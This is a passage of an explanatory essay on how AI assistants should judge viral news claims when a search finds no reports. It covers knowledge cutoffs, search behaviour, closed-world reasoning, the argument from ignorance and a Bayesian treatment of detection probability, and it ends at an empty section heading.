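# Should AI assistants reason from absence of evidence when judging viral claims?

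## How an AI assistant learns of events, and what it means to reason from silence

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions in ordinary language, and people increasingly use them to check the news. They often ask about viral claims, which are statements about recent events, true or false, that are spreading quickly on social media. Suppose that on the same morning, one user asks an assistant whether an explosion destroyed a capital city last week, and another asks whether a minister resigned twenty minutes ago. Each user has seen only a post. The assistant searches the web for both claims and finds no credible report of either.

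Silence here means that the assistant has found no credible report of the claimed event. It is much stronger evidence against some claims than others. If an explosion had destroyed a capital last week, millions of people would have seen it or lost someone in it. Foreign governments would have issued statements, airlines would have cancelled flights, and news organisations everywhere would have covered little else since. An assistant with a working search tool could hardly miss all of that, so finding nothing is very strong evidence that nothing of the kind happened. But if a minister resigned twenty minutes ago, perhaps only a few officials know. A reporter still has to hear of it, confirm it and publish it, and a search engine has to pick up the page. The search would probably find nothing whether or not the minister had resigned, so the assistant learns almost nothing from an empty result.

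The timing of an event matters as well as its size. If the minister supposedly resigned last week and no newspaper in the country has mentioned it since, the silence is some evidence that the resignation didn't happen. Silence about the explosion that supposedly happened four minutes ago is much weaker evidence, because a report may not have reached the assistant yet. How soon a report would arrive depends partly on how the assistant gets its information.

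### Memory and the knowledge cutoff

An AI assistant is built on a language model, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers that the developer sets by training. In the main stage, pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of a word in an enormous body of text, and an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers to give the correct fragment a higher probability. With enough training, the model can correctly complete a sentence about the capital of France, because many documents contain that fact. Further training, called post-training, then makes the model behave like an assistant. Anthropic (2026), the company that makes Claude, describes this sequence for Claude Sonnet 5.5, whose training data included public text from the internet, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models.

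From here on, "memory" means what a model can answer from its training alone, without searching. The model has no copy of its training documents to look through and no index of their subjects, so when it can't recall a fact, it cannot check whether the documents lacked that fact or the model failed to retain it. Anthropic's *Understanding knowledge gaps in AI models* describes a typical model's knowledge as solid on frequent, well-covered topics and thin on anything rare, recent or niche. A model may therefore remember nothing usable about a by-election in a small country, even if a dozen newspapers reported it years before the training.

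A model's training data also has a knowledge cutoff, the date after which it holds little or nothing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the specification page for a model of that name, lists a cutoff of 30 April 2026, so in December 2026 the model's training data covers little or nothing of the previous seven months. The gap can be much wider. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 system prompts* (2026) includes instructions dated 9 November 2026 for a small model whose reliable knowledge ends in January 2025, more than twenty-one months earlier.

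A model's knowledge cutoff is less sharp than a single date suggests. Anthropic has published two dates for some models. It trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on public information through July 2025, but describes the model's knowledge as most extensive and reliable only through January 2025. This is probably because people keep writing about an event for months and years, so the latest events before a training run have had the least written about them. *Dated Data* (2024), which estimated cutoffs from the outside, also found that a model's knowledge of a particular resource, such as Wikipedia, may correspond to a much older version than the developer's date implies. The paper attributes this to imperfect removal of duplicate documents and to new collections of web pages that contain a lot of old material. It gives the example of a person who takes tax advice from a model that has an advertised cutoff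 of 2023 but has learned the 2022 tax code.

Asking a model when its knowledge ends does not help much either. *LLMLagBench* (2025) compares the developer's stated cutoff date with the date the model gives and the date indicated by the benchmark's own tests. For Claude 3 Opus, a model from 2024, the developer's date was August 2023, and the model gave 2021. For Claude Sonnet 4, the developer's date was January 2025 and the model gave April 2024. The tests yielded two dates for Sonnet 4, February 2023 and December 2024, which suggests that its knowledge thinned out in steps. These models are old now, but it is still sensible to treat a model's own account of its cutoff as weak evidence.

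### How the assistant gets the date

A model's parameters stay the same as the months pass, so without help it cannot tell whether a conversation is taking place a week or two years after its training cutoff. The usual remedy is the system prompt, a text that the company running the product places before the user's first message in every conversation, normally hidden from the user. Anthropic's *System Prompts* (2026) gives the current date as an example of what such a text provides.

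The prompt that Anthropic published for Claude Opus 5 on 9 November 2026 gives the end of May 2026 as the model's reliable cutoff and has a slot that the software fills with the present date and time. In it, Anthropic asks Claude to answer as a highly informed person from May 2026 would when talking to someone from today. Such a person would know they had missed more than five months of news. Other companies that build products on Claude write their own system prompts, so none of this carries over automatically. If they leave out the date, the model has to guess it.

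A system prompt can also supply facts. The one for Haiku 4.5 includes a notice of company news from June 2026 and states that Claude knows of this news only from the notice. The prompt also states who won the US presidential election of November 2024, although that election came nearly three months before the model's reliable cutoff. Presumably Anthropic did not want the model to rely on its memory of events so close to the cutoff.

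The Opus 5 prompt tells Claude neither to confirm nor to deny claims about events after the cutoff that it cannot verify without search, unless a notice covers them. This instruction is for chats where Claude has only its memory to go on. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that the company publishes the prompt for some chats with web search turned off, but not the prompts for chats with search turned on, so outsiders cannot read what Claude should do when it has searched and found nothing.

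### Search

Search gives the model text newer than its training data. The software sends queries to a search engine and adds the results to the conversation, where the model can use them alongside the user's question. This does not change what the model learned in training, and in a new conversation the model starts again from that training and its system prompt.

OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* explains that ChatGPT typically rewrites a user's question into one or more targeted queries and may send more specific ones after looking at the first results. OpenAI also warns that the results can be incomplete or outdated. An empty result therefore means that specific queries, sent to specific providers at a specific time, found nothing. OpenAI's developer guide, *Web search*, describes a setting that lets developers restrict the tool to stored or indexed pages, which are unlikely to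 mention a resignation that happened twenty minutes ago.

In many products, the system also decides for each question whether to search. Google says Gemini analyses the user's message to determine whether a search can improve the answer. In OpenAI's developer tool, search is optional under the automatic setting, and developers who want it every time have to require it. Anthropic's *Web search tool* lists what should prompt Claude to search, including recent events, news, current prices and explicit requests to look something up. Claude answers directly when the question draws on established facts, mathematics or material already in the conversation.

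Viral claims do not always trigger a search, although by that list they should. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026), an article from the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University, reports that live search uses resources and slows the answer down, so platforms use automated routing to decide when to search. The companies do not disclose how the routing works. It can wrongly treat the training data as sufficient for a question that only fresh information could answer, and assistants have denied real events. A user who reads a flat denial with no links under it may be unable to tell whether the assistant searched.

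### Three kinds of silence

An assistant can find no evidence of an event in its memory, in search results, or in a record it has reason to regard as complete. It may report all three to the user in the same words, but they provide very different grounds for saying the event didn't happen.

An assistant has no memory of events after its knowledge cutoff, so its memory would be equally empty whether or not a claimed event had happened. If the assistant in the opening example had skipped the search, it would have recalled nothing about a destroyed capital or a resignation, and neither gap would have been evidence either way. It might still have doubted the explosion because capital cities are so rarely destroyed, but that reason doesn't depend on the missing memory. When an event would fall well before the cutoff, having no memory of it can be some evidence that it didn't happen, provided that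 people would have written about it a great deal.

Finding no reports in a web search can be stronger evidence than finding none in what the assistant learned in training, because the web may hold reports from this morning, but it counts only if the search ran. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, a search that succeeds but matches no pages returns an empty list, while a search that fails, for instance because the assistant has used up its allowance of searches, returns an error. An assistant that overlooks this difference and tells the user "I found no reports" after an error is treating a failed search as evidence about the news.

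The third case is a missing entry in a record known to be complete. If a company's database lists every employee and a name is not on it, that person does not work there. *On Closed World Data Bases* (Reiter, 1977) is the classic statement of this way of reading a database. Under the closed-world assumption, a simple statement that cannot be proved from the database is treated as false. Under the open-world assumption, a missing statement may be true or false, and only a proof settles the question. Most large collections of facts should be read under the open-world assumption. *Machine Knowledge* (2020) gives the example of a knowledge base (a structured collection of facts) that lists 500 songs by Bob Dylan. A system with only this list has to answer "maybe" when asked whether Dylan wrote the anthem of Vanuatu, even though the suggestion is absurd.

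Neither assumption works as a general policy. Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues (2023), in *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases*, observe that a system can never answer "no" under the open-world assumption, while under the closed-world assumption it answers "no" when it should withhold an answer. They describe intermediate schemes that treat some parts of a collection as complete and leave the rest open. For example, a knowledge base might list every physicist Marie Curie advised but only a few of her awards. A physicist missing from the first list was not her advisee, but she may still have won an award missing from the second.

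*ClosureBench* (Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi, 2026) turns this distinction into a test for language models. In one scenario, a software service has passed its unit tests but also needs an approval before it may go live, and the record contains no approval. If the record of approvals is complete, the service may not go live. If the record is incomplete, the answer is unknown, even though the visible facts are the same. Most of the six models tested made errors on such cases, some by answering "unknown" when the record was complete and some by answering "false" when it was incomplete.

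The web is an incomplete record of events, and how incomplete depends on the kind of event and how recently it happened. It would almost certainly report the destruction of a capital city a week ago, but it could easily miss a resignation twenty minutes ago. Coverage is the degree to which a set of sources would report an event of a given kind if it happened. ClosureBench states in each prompt which parts of the record are complete, but viral claims come with no such statement, so an assistant has to judge the coverage for each claim.

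### Three verdicts and two errors

After judging a viral claim, an assistant can tell the user that it is true, false, or unverified, which means that the available evidence does not settle it. "Unverified" describes the state of the evidence. It is not a polite "no", and an assistant that uses it as one misleads the user.

An assistant can make two errors, wrongful dismissal (telling the user that a true claim is false) and wrongful acceptance (telling the user that a false claim is true). It could avoid both by answering "unverified" to everything, but then it could not give a frightened person who asks about the destroyed capital the plain "no" they could reasonably expect. An assistant that answers "false" whenever it finds nothing would be right about the capital, but it would wrongly dismiss the resignation if the minister really had resigned that morning. The question is when an assistant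 that has found no credible report of an event may tell the user that the event did not happen, and how its developers can test and train it to recognise those cases.

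## When silence is evidence that a claim is false

An assistant that answers "no, that did not happen" because it found no report is relying on a short argument:

1. If the event had happened, a credible source would have reported it by now.
2. If a credible source had reported it, the assistant would have found the report.
3. The assistant has found no such report.
4. Therefore the event probably did not happen.

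An assistant can safely assume that if a capital city had been destroyed last week, there would be reports of it and a search would find them. If the claim is that a minister resigned twenty minutes ago, the assistant can at best guess that reports would exist by now. A search can also miss reports that do exist, for instance when the search tool reads only stored pages.

Small doubts about the two steps compound. Suppose a credible source would have had a 90% chance of reporting the event, and the assistant would have had a 90% chance of finding the report if there was one. The chance of both is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. The detection probability, d, is this combined chance that the assistant would have found a credible report by now if the claim were true.

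### "If that were true I would have heard about it by now"

People make the same argument in conversation, usually in one sentence. The philosopher Sanford Goldberg used that sentence as a title. *If that were true I would have heard about it by now* (Goldberg, 2011) followed his book chapter on the same idea from the year before. Pedersen and Kallestrup (2013), in *The epistemology of absence-based inference*, credit him with the first systematic account of when such reasoning gives knowledge. They list his five conditions: source existence, reliable coverage, sufficient interval, silence and receptivity. If all five hold and the belief is true, the person knows it, though each condition can be harder to meet than it looks.

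Source existence means that somebody is in a position to report events of this kind. Suppose a landslide buries a village and destroys the phone mast in a district with no newspaper or resident correspondent. Dozens of people may have died, but until a reporter or an aid worker gets there, nobody can tell the outside world. If a user relays a rumour of the landslide on the first day, a search that finds no reports is very weak evidence that the rumour is false.

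Reliable coverage is more demanding, because the sources must report nearly everything of the relevant kind. Levy (2026), in *Social Epistemic Warrant?*, gives a case where they would not. A video claims that the range for climate sensitivity, the warming that a doubling of carbon dioxide would cause, is 2.45 to 3.98 degrees Celsius, rather than the 2.5 to 4 given by the UN's climate panel. Journalists write about the climate every day, but Levy thinks a viewer could not dismiss the claim just because they hadn't heard it elsewhere, since such a small revision would not make the news. The same goes for a new date for the Bronze Age eruption of Santorini. An assistant therefore has to ask whether the press would report the particular claim, not just whether it covers the subject.

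How long a silence must last before it counts as evidence depends on who controls the information. North Korean state media announced on 19 December 2011 that Kim Jong Il had died two days earlier. Anyone who assumed on 18 December that his death would already be known would have been wrong, although a few hours would have been enough for news of a French president's death. The wait also depends on how news spreads. Pedersen and Kallestrup discuss the philosopher Axel Gelfert's proposed requirement that evidence must spread beyond the source that first has it. A global news agency relies on its reporters in the field, and national agencies rely on the global one, so reporters can know a story before the national agencies do.

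The silence condition, that no report has reached the person, can fail even when a claim is false. On 30 December 2012, as Pedersen and Kallestrup mention, the website of *Der Spiegel* prematurely published an obituary of the elder George Bush, who lived until 2018. An assistant that searched at that moment could have found what looked like a credible report of his death. The condition still holds, however, when a thousand posts repeat one unsourced rumour, because none of them is a credible report.

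Receptivity is about whether a report would have reached the person judging the claim. Someone who spent the week on a boat without a phone cannot say that they would have heard by now. An assistant can be in a similar position without knowing it. If a dam fails in southern India and Tamil newspapers report it within the hour, an assistant that searches only in English may find nothing because its search was too narrow.

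Levy stresses that these conditions depend on the world: a belief has the support of good coverage when the sources really are reliable and the news really does circulate, whatever the believer thinks. People can wrongly think they have that support, and they may be unable to tell from the inside whether they are right to say "I would have heard." A language model's judgment that a story would have surfaced is presumably no substitute, either, for facts about who reports such stories, how quickly, and whether the model's search would reach them.

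### Why textbooks called it a fallacy

Logic textbooks have long listed a close relative of this reasoning as a fallacy called the "argument from ignorance", a name that goes back to John Locke. The fallacy is to conclude that a statement is false because nobody has proved it true, or true because nobody has proved it false. A standard example is "Ghosts exist, because nobody has proven that they don't." The textbooks are right as far as deductive logic goes, since a statement can be true without anyone having proved it.

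But people use arguments of almost the same form all the time and seem right to do so. *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?* (Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir, 2005) compares the ghost argument with a more respectable one, that a drug is safe because no one has found any side effects. Pedersen and Kallestrup note that the textbooks did allow for exceptions. Douglas Walton, a philosopher of argument, explained many of these exceptions by supplying a missing premise, that if the claim were true, I would have evidence of it. If I have no such evidence, it follows by a valid deduction called modus tollens that the claim is false, so the only question left is whether the premise is true.

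In real life, silence rarely proves a claim false. A drug trial would probably reveal a side effect, and a newspaper would probably report a crash, but neither is certain. Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, therefore treat arguments from ignorance as arguments about probability. They consider the textbook examples inductive arguments that are weak because of their content. An argument's strength depends on how probable the conclusion was beforehand and how good the test is. The quality of a drug trial, for example, depends on how often it would detect a real harmful effect and how often it would raise a false alarm about a harmless drug. Hahn and colleagues apply this to ghosts. We doubt our ability to detect ghosts and thought them improbable to begin with, so the failure to detect or disprove them is hardly evidence either way.

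In a 2004 experiment, Oaksford and Hahn tested whether people respond to these factors by giving participants short dialogues on two topics. Participants found positive arguments more convincing than negative ones, were more convinced by fifty studies than by one, and took into account how strongly a character in the dialogue had initially believed the conclusion.

The 2005 paper repeated this with four new topics, including the privatisation of public transport and the dangers of cloning. Seventy-three students and staff at Cardiff University read dialogues in which one speaker tries to convince another, and rated from 0 to 10 how convinced the listener should now be. The source mattered most, with arguments from a reliable one, such as a research body, averaging 5.58, and those from an unreliable one, such as passers-by in a television street interview, averaging 3.21. The averages were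 closer for positive and negative arguments (4.53 and 4.27) and for stronger and weaker initial beliefs (4.47 and 4.32). All three differences were statistically significant. However, the experiment is only loosely relevant to silence, because the "negative" version of the transport dialogue argued that privatisation was not beneficial, which is a denial rather than silence.

The second experiment in that paper is closer to the problem of viral claims. It concerned epistemic closure, the degree to which a record contains everything of its kind, and grew out of an example about a staff picnic. The organiser says that Smith has not said he isn't coming. If nobody has replied to the invitation yet, we learn nothing about whether Smith will come. Each reply from someone else strengthens the inference that he will, and if everyone else has replied, he will probably be there. The closed-world assumption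 treats completeness as all or nothing, but in this example it is a matter of degree.

Seventy-two undergraduates judged arguments from four records: a train timetable, a library catalogue, a patient's medical notes, and a newspaper archive that might mention a secret treaty. For each record, some participants read an argument from what it stated and others read an argument from what it left out. Both their ratings and the gap between the two kinds of argument depended strongly on the record. Omissions always convinced them less than a direct statement that something was so, but still convinced them somewhat. When the library catalogue did not say that a book was missing, they rated the conclusion that it was on the shelf 6.16 out of 10. When the catalogue did not say that the book was there, which is the form the ghost argument takes, they rated the conclusion that it was absent 4.0.

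A later paper by Hahn added epistemic closure to the mathematics to explain how faint praise can count against someone. If a reference for a job applicant mentions only punctuality and good manners, the reader's opinion of the applicant may fall, because a referee with anything better to report would have reported it. The same pattern can arise when an assistant's search does find something. Suppose the claim is that an explosion has levelled a factory, and the fire service's latest update describes only a small kitchen fire at that address. The update partly confirms the story, since there was a fire, but it is also strong evidence against the explosion, which the fire service would be unlikely to leave out.

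*When Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* (2017) studied how people judge whether something that has not occurred so far could still happen or never will. Two experiments varied how surprising the absence was, and participants told coincidences from real patterns much as a simple probabilistic model would. Similarly, someone who waits an hour at a bus stop without seeing a number 12 should suspect that the number 12 does not stop there if it normally runs every ten minutes, but has little reason to suspect this if it runs every three hours.

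These experiments show that ordinary people respond to the right factors when someone lays out the case for them, but not that people estimate those factors well on their own, which is the harder part of judging a viral claim.

### Why an empty search lowers the probability

The popular motto "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" contradicts this. Donald Rumsfeld, then US defence secretary, used it in 2002 about weapons that UN inspectors had not found in Iraq, and the astronomer Carl Sagan used it about intelligent life on other planets. Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, argues that the motto is false in most such cases, and the proof is only a few lines long.

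Let H be the claim and E the finding of some evidence for it, such as bear tracks in the snow outside a cabin or, for a viral claim, a credible report. P(H) is the probability of the claim before the search, and P(E|H) is the probability of finding the evidence if the claim is true. The symbol ¬ means "not". Stephens makes three assumptions:

- **Uncertainty.** P(H) is below 1, so the claim is not already certain.
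- **Genuine evidence.** P(E|H) is greater than P(E|¬H). Bear tracks are more likely if a bear has been there than if it has not.
- **Total evidence.** The reasoner takes account of everything else they know.

If finding tracks is more likely when a bear has visited, then finding none is less likely when a bear has visited: P(¬E|H) is smaller than P(¬E|¬H). The overall probability of finding none, P(¬E), is an average of those two figures, weighted by how probable H and ¬H are, so it lies between them and is larger than P(¬E|H). Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of an observation, then gives

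P(H|¬E) = P(H) × P(¬E|H) / P(¬E).

The fraction is smaller than 1, so the probability of H goes down unless H was already certain or impossible.

The assumptions are stricter than they seem. Suppose you are sharing the cabin with a friend who likes to cover up bear tracks. You will see no tracks whether or not a bear came, so the clean snow isn't evidence either way, and someone who forgot about the friend would wrongly conclude that it was. Similarly, if a government can stop every newspaper from printing a story, the lack of coverage isn't evidence that a viral claim is false. The proof also requires that someone has searched. If you never look outside, the chance that you see tracks is about zero with or without a bear, so not seeing them isn't evidence that no bear came. Stephens gives the example of a drug that nobody has checked for side effects. The absence of known side effects is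 not even slight evidence that the drug is safe.

Eva and Hartmann point out that standard Bayesian theory has no established procedure for revising a belief on the absence of relevant evidence. In one of their examples, a person leaves a fan on overnight because there is no good reason to think it dangerous, and it is unclear what that person has observed. This is a real difficulty for someone who has merely never come across a reason, but a smaller one for an assistant that has run a search. "These queries returned no credible report at three o'clock" is an ordinary observation, and one can ask how probable it would be if the claim were true and if it were false.

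Stephens adds that the proof shows only the direction of the change, not its size. A drop from 20% to 19.9% would be consistent with the proof, and no assistant should rely on so small a drop to tell a user that an event did not happen.

### How far the probability falls

The size of the change depends on two quantities besides d. The prior is the probability the assistant gives the claim before looking for other reports. It already takes into account that somebody posted the claim, so the assistant should not count the post again as evidence. The false-report probability, f, is the chance that the assistant would find a credible-looking report even if the claim were false. It has to allow for cases like the Bush obituary.

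The calculation is simplest in odds, meaning the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A prior of 20% is 0.20/0.80, or odds of 0.25. If the claim is true, the assistant finds a report with probability d, so it finds nothing with probability 1 − d. If the claim is false, it finds nothing with probability 1 − f. Bayes' theorem gives the probability that the claim is true after silence as P(H)(1 − d)/P(silence), and the probability that it is false as P(¬H)(1 − f)/P(silence). Dividing one by the other cancels P(silence) and leaves

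posterior odds = prior odds × (1 − d)/(1 − f).

The updated odds that the claim is true are the starting odds multiplied by the chance of silence if the claim is true, then divided by the chance of silence if it is false.

The table shows a thousand hypothetical viral claims in three situations. Each claim has a prior of 20%, so 200 are true and 800 are false. These numbers are illustrative, not measured.

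| Situation | d | f | True claims met with silence | False claims met with silence | Chance that a claim met with silence is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire closed a major airport yesterday; the assistant searched | 0.95 | 0.05 | 10 of 200 | 760 of 800 | about 1.3% |
| Fire at a small-town warehouse an hour ago; the assistant searched | 0.30 | 0.05 | 140 of 200 | 760 of 800 | about 16% |
| Event after the knowledge cutoff; the assistant did not search | 0 | 0 | 200 of 200 | 800 of 800 | 20% |

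In the airport case, silence multiplies the odds by 0.05/0.95, reducing them from 0.25 to about 0.013, so the claim is very probably false. In the warehouse case, silence multiplies the odds by 0.70/0.95, so the claim becomes only slightly less probable. In the last row, the assistant relies on a memory that could not contain the event, so the fraction is 1/1 and the odds stay the same.

When d is high, the result is much more sensitive to d than to f. If d in the airport case were 0.99, the final probability would drop from 1.3% to about 0.3%. If d were 0.80, it would be about 5%. Lowering f from 0.05 to 0.01 barely changes the result. An assistant that slightly overrates its own search can therefore underestimate the probability that a claim is true by a factor of several, so estimating d deserves most of the effort (see "How to estimate whether an event would have been reported by now").

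The formula also shows that the four-step argument at the start of this section is incomplete. Even if steps 1 to 3 are sound, the conclusion may not follow, because the prior may be high. Suppose an assistant is 99% sure that a long-scheduled national election took place yesterday, and then finds no report of it. With d at 0.95 and f at 0.05, the probability that the election took place is still about 84%, so the assistant would do better to suspect its search tool than to say the election didn't happen.

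A low prior can mislead in the opposite way. If an outlandish claim has a prior of one in a thousand and the search is so poor that d is only 0.30, the claim's probability after silence is about 0.07%. The assistant may well tell the user that the claim is almost certainly false, but that was already true before the search. If the assistant gives the empty search as its reason, it teaches the user to trust empty searches, and the user may then wrongly dismiss a more plausible claim, such as a report of a warehouse fire.

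Finding a report is often more informative than finding none. Oaksford and Hahn worked out when this is true for a claim that starts at even odds, and with their drug tests in mind they expected it to be true often. Let d be the chance of finding a report if the claim is true, and f the chance if it is false. When d is larger than f, a report is more informative than silence whenever 1 − f is larger than d. With d at 0.30 and f at 0.05, a credible report would raise a 50% claim to about 86%, while silence would lower it only to about 42%. For fresh or minor events, then, an assistant should be quicker to believe a claim because of a good report than to disbelieve it because there is none.

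### Why silence cannot also confirm the claim

In February 1942 Earl Warren, then attorney general of California and later Chief Justice, testified to a congressional committee about Japanese Americans on the West Coast. They had committed no sabotage since the attack on Pearl Harbor. Warren called the lack of sabotage "the most ominous sign in our whole situation", because he took it to mean that saboteurs were holding back for a coordinated strike. That year the government forced about 120,000 people of Japanese ancestry from their homes and detained them.

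The absence of sabotage was certain if there were no saboteurs, but only likely if a disciplined group was waiting for a signal, since somebody might have acted early or been caught preparing. It was therefore at least as probable without saboteurs as with them, so it could not be evidence that they existed. It did make patient saboteurs more probable relative to impatient ones, and Warren may have confused that comparison with the one between saboteurs and no saboteurs.

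Before a search, the probability of a claim must equal the average of its probabilities after each possible result, weighted by how likely each result is. In the airport case, the assistant has a 23% chance of finding a credible report, which would raise the claim's probability from 20% to about 83%, and a 77% chance of finding nothing, which would lower it to 1.3%. The weighted average is 20%. So if finding a report would make the claim more likely, finding nothing must make it less likely.

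Users who believe a viral claim often explain an empty search as Warren did, by saying that someone is covering up the event. This changes the claim from "the airport burned down" to "the airport burned down and every news organisation, airline and passenger is hiding it", which was far less probable to begin with because so many people would have to cooperate. For the new claim, d is close to zero, so silence no longer counts against it. With f at 0.05, silence raises the odds by about 5%. But if d is zero, a credible report of the fire would have to count against the claim, since it would show that the cover-up had failed or never existed. Few people who allege a cover-up would accept that a front-page story about the fire refuted their claim.

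### Objections to relying on silence

Critics of arguments from silence mostly accept the arithmetic. Their worry is about what people and assistants do with it.

One worry is that an assistant that reasons "I would have heard" will end a conversation too soon. Hundleby (2021), in *Epistemic Coverage and Argument Closure*, treats Goldberg's account as a special case of Walton's theory, in which the norms of good argument entitle people to regard a question as closed. Coverage is a limiting case of that theory because the hearer dismisses a surprising claim with almost no discussion. Hundleby thinks such a dismissal can be justified, but she also repeats Walton's warning against treating a provisional conclusion as definitive, and dismissing a claim early makes that mistake easier. The user who asked about the airport may have a photograph, a link or a sister who works there, and an assistant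 that immediately answers "false" will probably never learn of it.

The odds formula shows that this objection is only partly right. As long as d is below 1, silence never reduces a claim's probability to zero, so new evidence can still raise it. If the assistant has put the airport fire at 1.3% and then sees a report that is nineteen times as likely if the fire is real as if it is not, the probability returns to 20%. But the formula doesn't make the assistant look again or ask the user what they have seen.

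A deeper objection concerns epistemic bubbles, which are networks of sources that leave out relevant information, often unintentionally. Suppose someone who reads only media that support one party hears that a leading member of that party has taken bribes. They assume their sources would have mentioned it and conclude that it is a lie. From what they can observe, they cannot distinguish this from a sound use of the argument. As Levy describes coverage, a person may also dismiss a claim from outside their trusted sources because those sources have not reported it. Inside a bubble, this would lead them to reject the reports that could show them what their sources leave out.

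Goldberg's conditions correctly classify this belief as unjustified, because the reliable coverage condition fails. That doesn't much help the person in the bubble, who thinks the condition holds. It is more useful to check what the sources have reported in the past. If these media failed to report the party's last three proven scandals, d is low for a fourth, however reliable they seem to the reader. An assistant can make this check and search media that the user never opens, but it will miss whatever its search engine leaves out.

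The argument can also fail for a person with good and varied sources. By the World Bank's figures, the share of humanity in extreme poverty has fallen from more than a third in 1990 to about a tenth. Someone who has read a serious newspaper every day for thirty years might reject this claim because they think they would have heard. The fall was one of the largest changes of their lifetime, but it was spread over some ten thousand days and was hardly ever the most newsworthy thing that happened on any of them. Newspapers are good at reporting sudden events and much worse at conveying slow trends, so an enormous change can have a low detection probability for someone who waits to hear of it.

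This reader also never looked, though one search would have turned up the World Bank's figures. Levy argues that coverage protects people where it matters, in the broad outlines of beliefs central to public policy, but world poverty is surely central to public policy and the reader was still wrong about it. "I have not heard of it" and "I searched for it and found nothing" have different values of d, and the difference can be very large for slow changes. An assistant that could search but answers such a question from a general impression of the news is in the same position as the reader.

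## How to estimate whether an event would have been reported by now

Nobody can look up the detection probability, d, for a new claim. An assistant can estimate it by following a report from the event to the assistant and judging how likely the report is to get through each stage. This is easier than guessing directly whether the assistant would have found a report by now, because a single guess lumps together several ways a report can fail to arrive.

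### From the event to the assistant

Suppose a post says that a fire destroyed a factory yesterday. If the post is true, five more things have to happen before the assistant has a credible report:

1. Someone who is able to tell others witnesses the fire or its results.
2. A credible outlet reports it.
3. The search provider adds the report to its index, the stored collection of pages that a search engine looks through.
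4. The assistant's query retrieves the report.
5. The assistant reads the report and recognises that it concerns this fire.

The detection probability is the product of five probabilities:

d = P(witnessed) × P(reported | witnessed) × P(indexed | reported) × P(retrieved | indexed) × P(read | retrieved).

Each probability should assume that the claim is true and the earlier steps have succeeded, and should cover only what would have happened by now. Suppose somebody almost certainly saw the factory burn (0.99), a credible outlet would probably have reported it (0.9), the search provider would probably have indexed the report (0.9), and the assistant would probably have retrieved and read it (0.9 for both together). Then d is 0.99 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.72, so the assistant would miss more than a quarter of true events like this one even though each step is likely to succeed. With a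 prior of 20% and f at 0.05, the odds after finding no report are 0.25 × 0.28/0.95, or about 0.07, which leaves the claim with a probability of about 7%.

The conditions in the formula matter because the links tend to fail together. If the factory is in a village with one weekly newspaper, the fire is less likely to make the news, and a search engine is less likely to have visited the newspaper's website since the fire. A developer who uses the average indexing rate for all news articles, most of which come from much larger sites, will overestimate d for the village.

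A developer can measure d directly if an independent record of events exists. They could take fifty fires from a fire brigade's log, have the assistant search for each as if a user had just asked about it, and count how many it finds. If it finds twenty, d for such fires is about 0.4, though a sample this small is consistent with values from about 0.28 to 0.54. The fires have to come from the log because fires taken from a newspaper archive would all have passed the second link already, and the estimate would be too high.

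Without a complete log of events, comparing two incomplete lists can help estimate how many events each one missed. *Reuters Tracer* (Liu, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2017) describes a system that the news agency built to detect events from Twitter posts. Two news experts listed 74 events in the Philippines from August and September 2016, including fires, floods and terror attacks. Tracer, which works only in English, found 50 of them and another 12 that the experts had missed. Biologists use this kind of overlap to estimate the size of an animal population. If the two lists were independent, Tracer would have found the same share of all events as it did of the experts' list, 68%. Its 62 finds would then imply about 92 events, of which the experts had listed about 80%. Both lists probably favoured bigger events, so the true total was probably higher and both percentages lower.

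### How quickly reports arrive

People who are already watching something post about it within seconds. *Human as Real-Time Sensors of Social and Physical Events* (2011) found an average delay of 17 seconds before the first tweets about touchdowns and other moments in televised American football games. Posts about sudden events take longer because nobody is waiting for them. *It Doesn't Break Just on Twitter* (2014) found that the first Facebook post came after 11 minutes on average for a group of events that included the Boston Marathon bombing, two earthquakes and a train derailment. A crowd with phones can be much faster. When a gunman shot the American activist Charlie Kirk at an outdoor event in September 2025, video was online "almost instantly", according to an Associated Press story quoted in Political Wire's *Graphic Video of Charlie Kirk Killing Was Everywhere* (2025).

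News agencies take longer than witnesses to report an event because they have to hear of it and check it. Liu and colleagues studied 66 high-profile stories from December 2015 to February 2017, comparing when Tracer, a system that detects news on Twitter, found each story with when the first of six large news organisations reported it. Tracer was ahead by an average of 27 minutes on unexpected events, and by 53 minutes when the first source was a local authority, such as a fire department. Journalists were faster on expected events, such as election results. When a gunman opened fire on a Las Vegas concert in October 2017, Tracer detected a witness's tweet at 1:22 a.m. Eastern time, about 17 minutes after the first shots. Reuters sent its alert at 1:49.

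Once one outlet has a story, others follow quickly. Cagé, Hervé and Viaud (2017), in *The Production of Information in an Online World*, collected all of the roughly 2.5 million documents that the main French news media published online in 2013 and grouped articles about the same event. In half of the cases, a second outlet followed within 22 minutes, or within 11 minutes if a news agency had broken the story. The average was 169 minutes because some stories took hours to spread. These times don't include the delay between the event and the first report.

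For a sudden event in a well-connected city, then, the first post might appear within ten minutes, an agency alert within an hour, and other outlets' articles soon after. *Newswire versus Social Media for Disaster Response and Recovery* (2019) matched tweets about disasters with news articles on the same information, and the tweet came first in about 92% of pairs. Users who ask an assistant about a viral post as soon as they see it will therefore often ask before any article exists, when d is lowest.

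All these studies looked at events that did reach the news or social media. They measure how long a report takes to arrive, and contain no information about events that nobody ever reported. It therefore helps to separate the two questions:

d(t) = c × s(t).

The chance d that the assistant would have found a credible report by time t, if the claim were true, is c × s(t). Here c is the chance that it would ever find one, and s(t) is the share of those eventual finds that would be available by time t. Suppose c is 0.72 for the factory fire and, for illustration, that s is 0.25 after half an hour, 0.5 after an hour and 0.9 after a day. Then d is 0.18, 0.36 and 0.65 at those times, and finding no report lowers the claim's probability from 20% to about 17%, 14% and 8%. However long the assistant waits, finding no report can't lower the probability below about 7%, because some factory fires never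 produce a report that it could find. To get further, it would need a better search or another kind of source, such as the fire brigade.

### What keeps a true event out of the news

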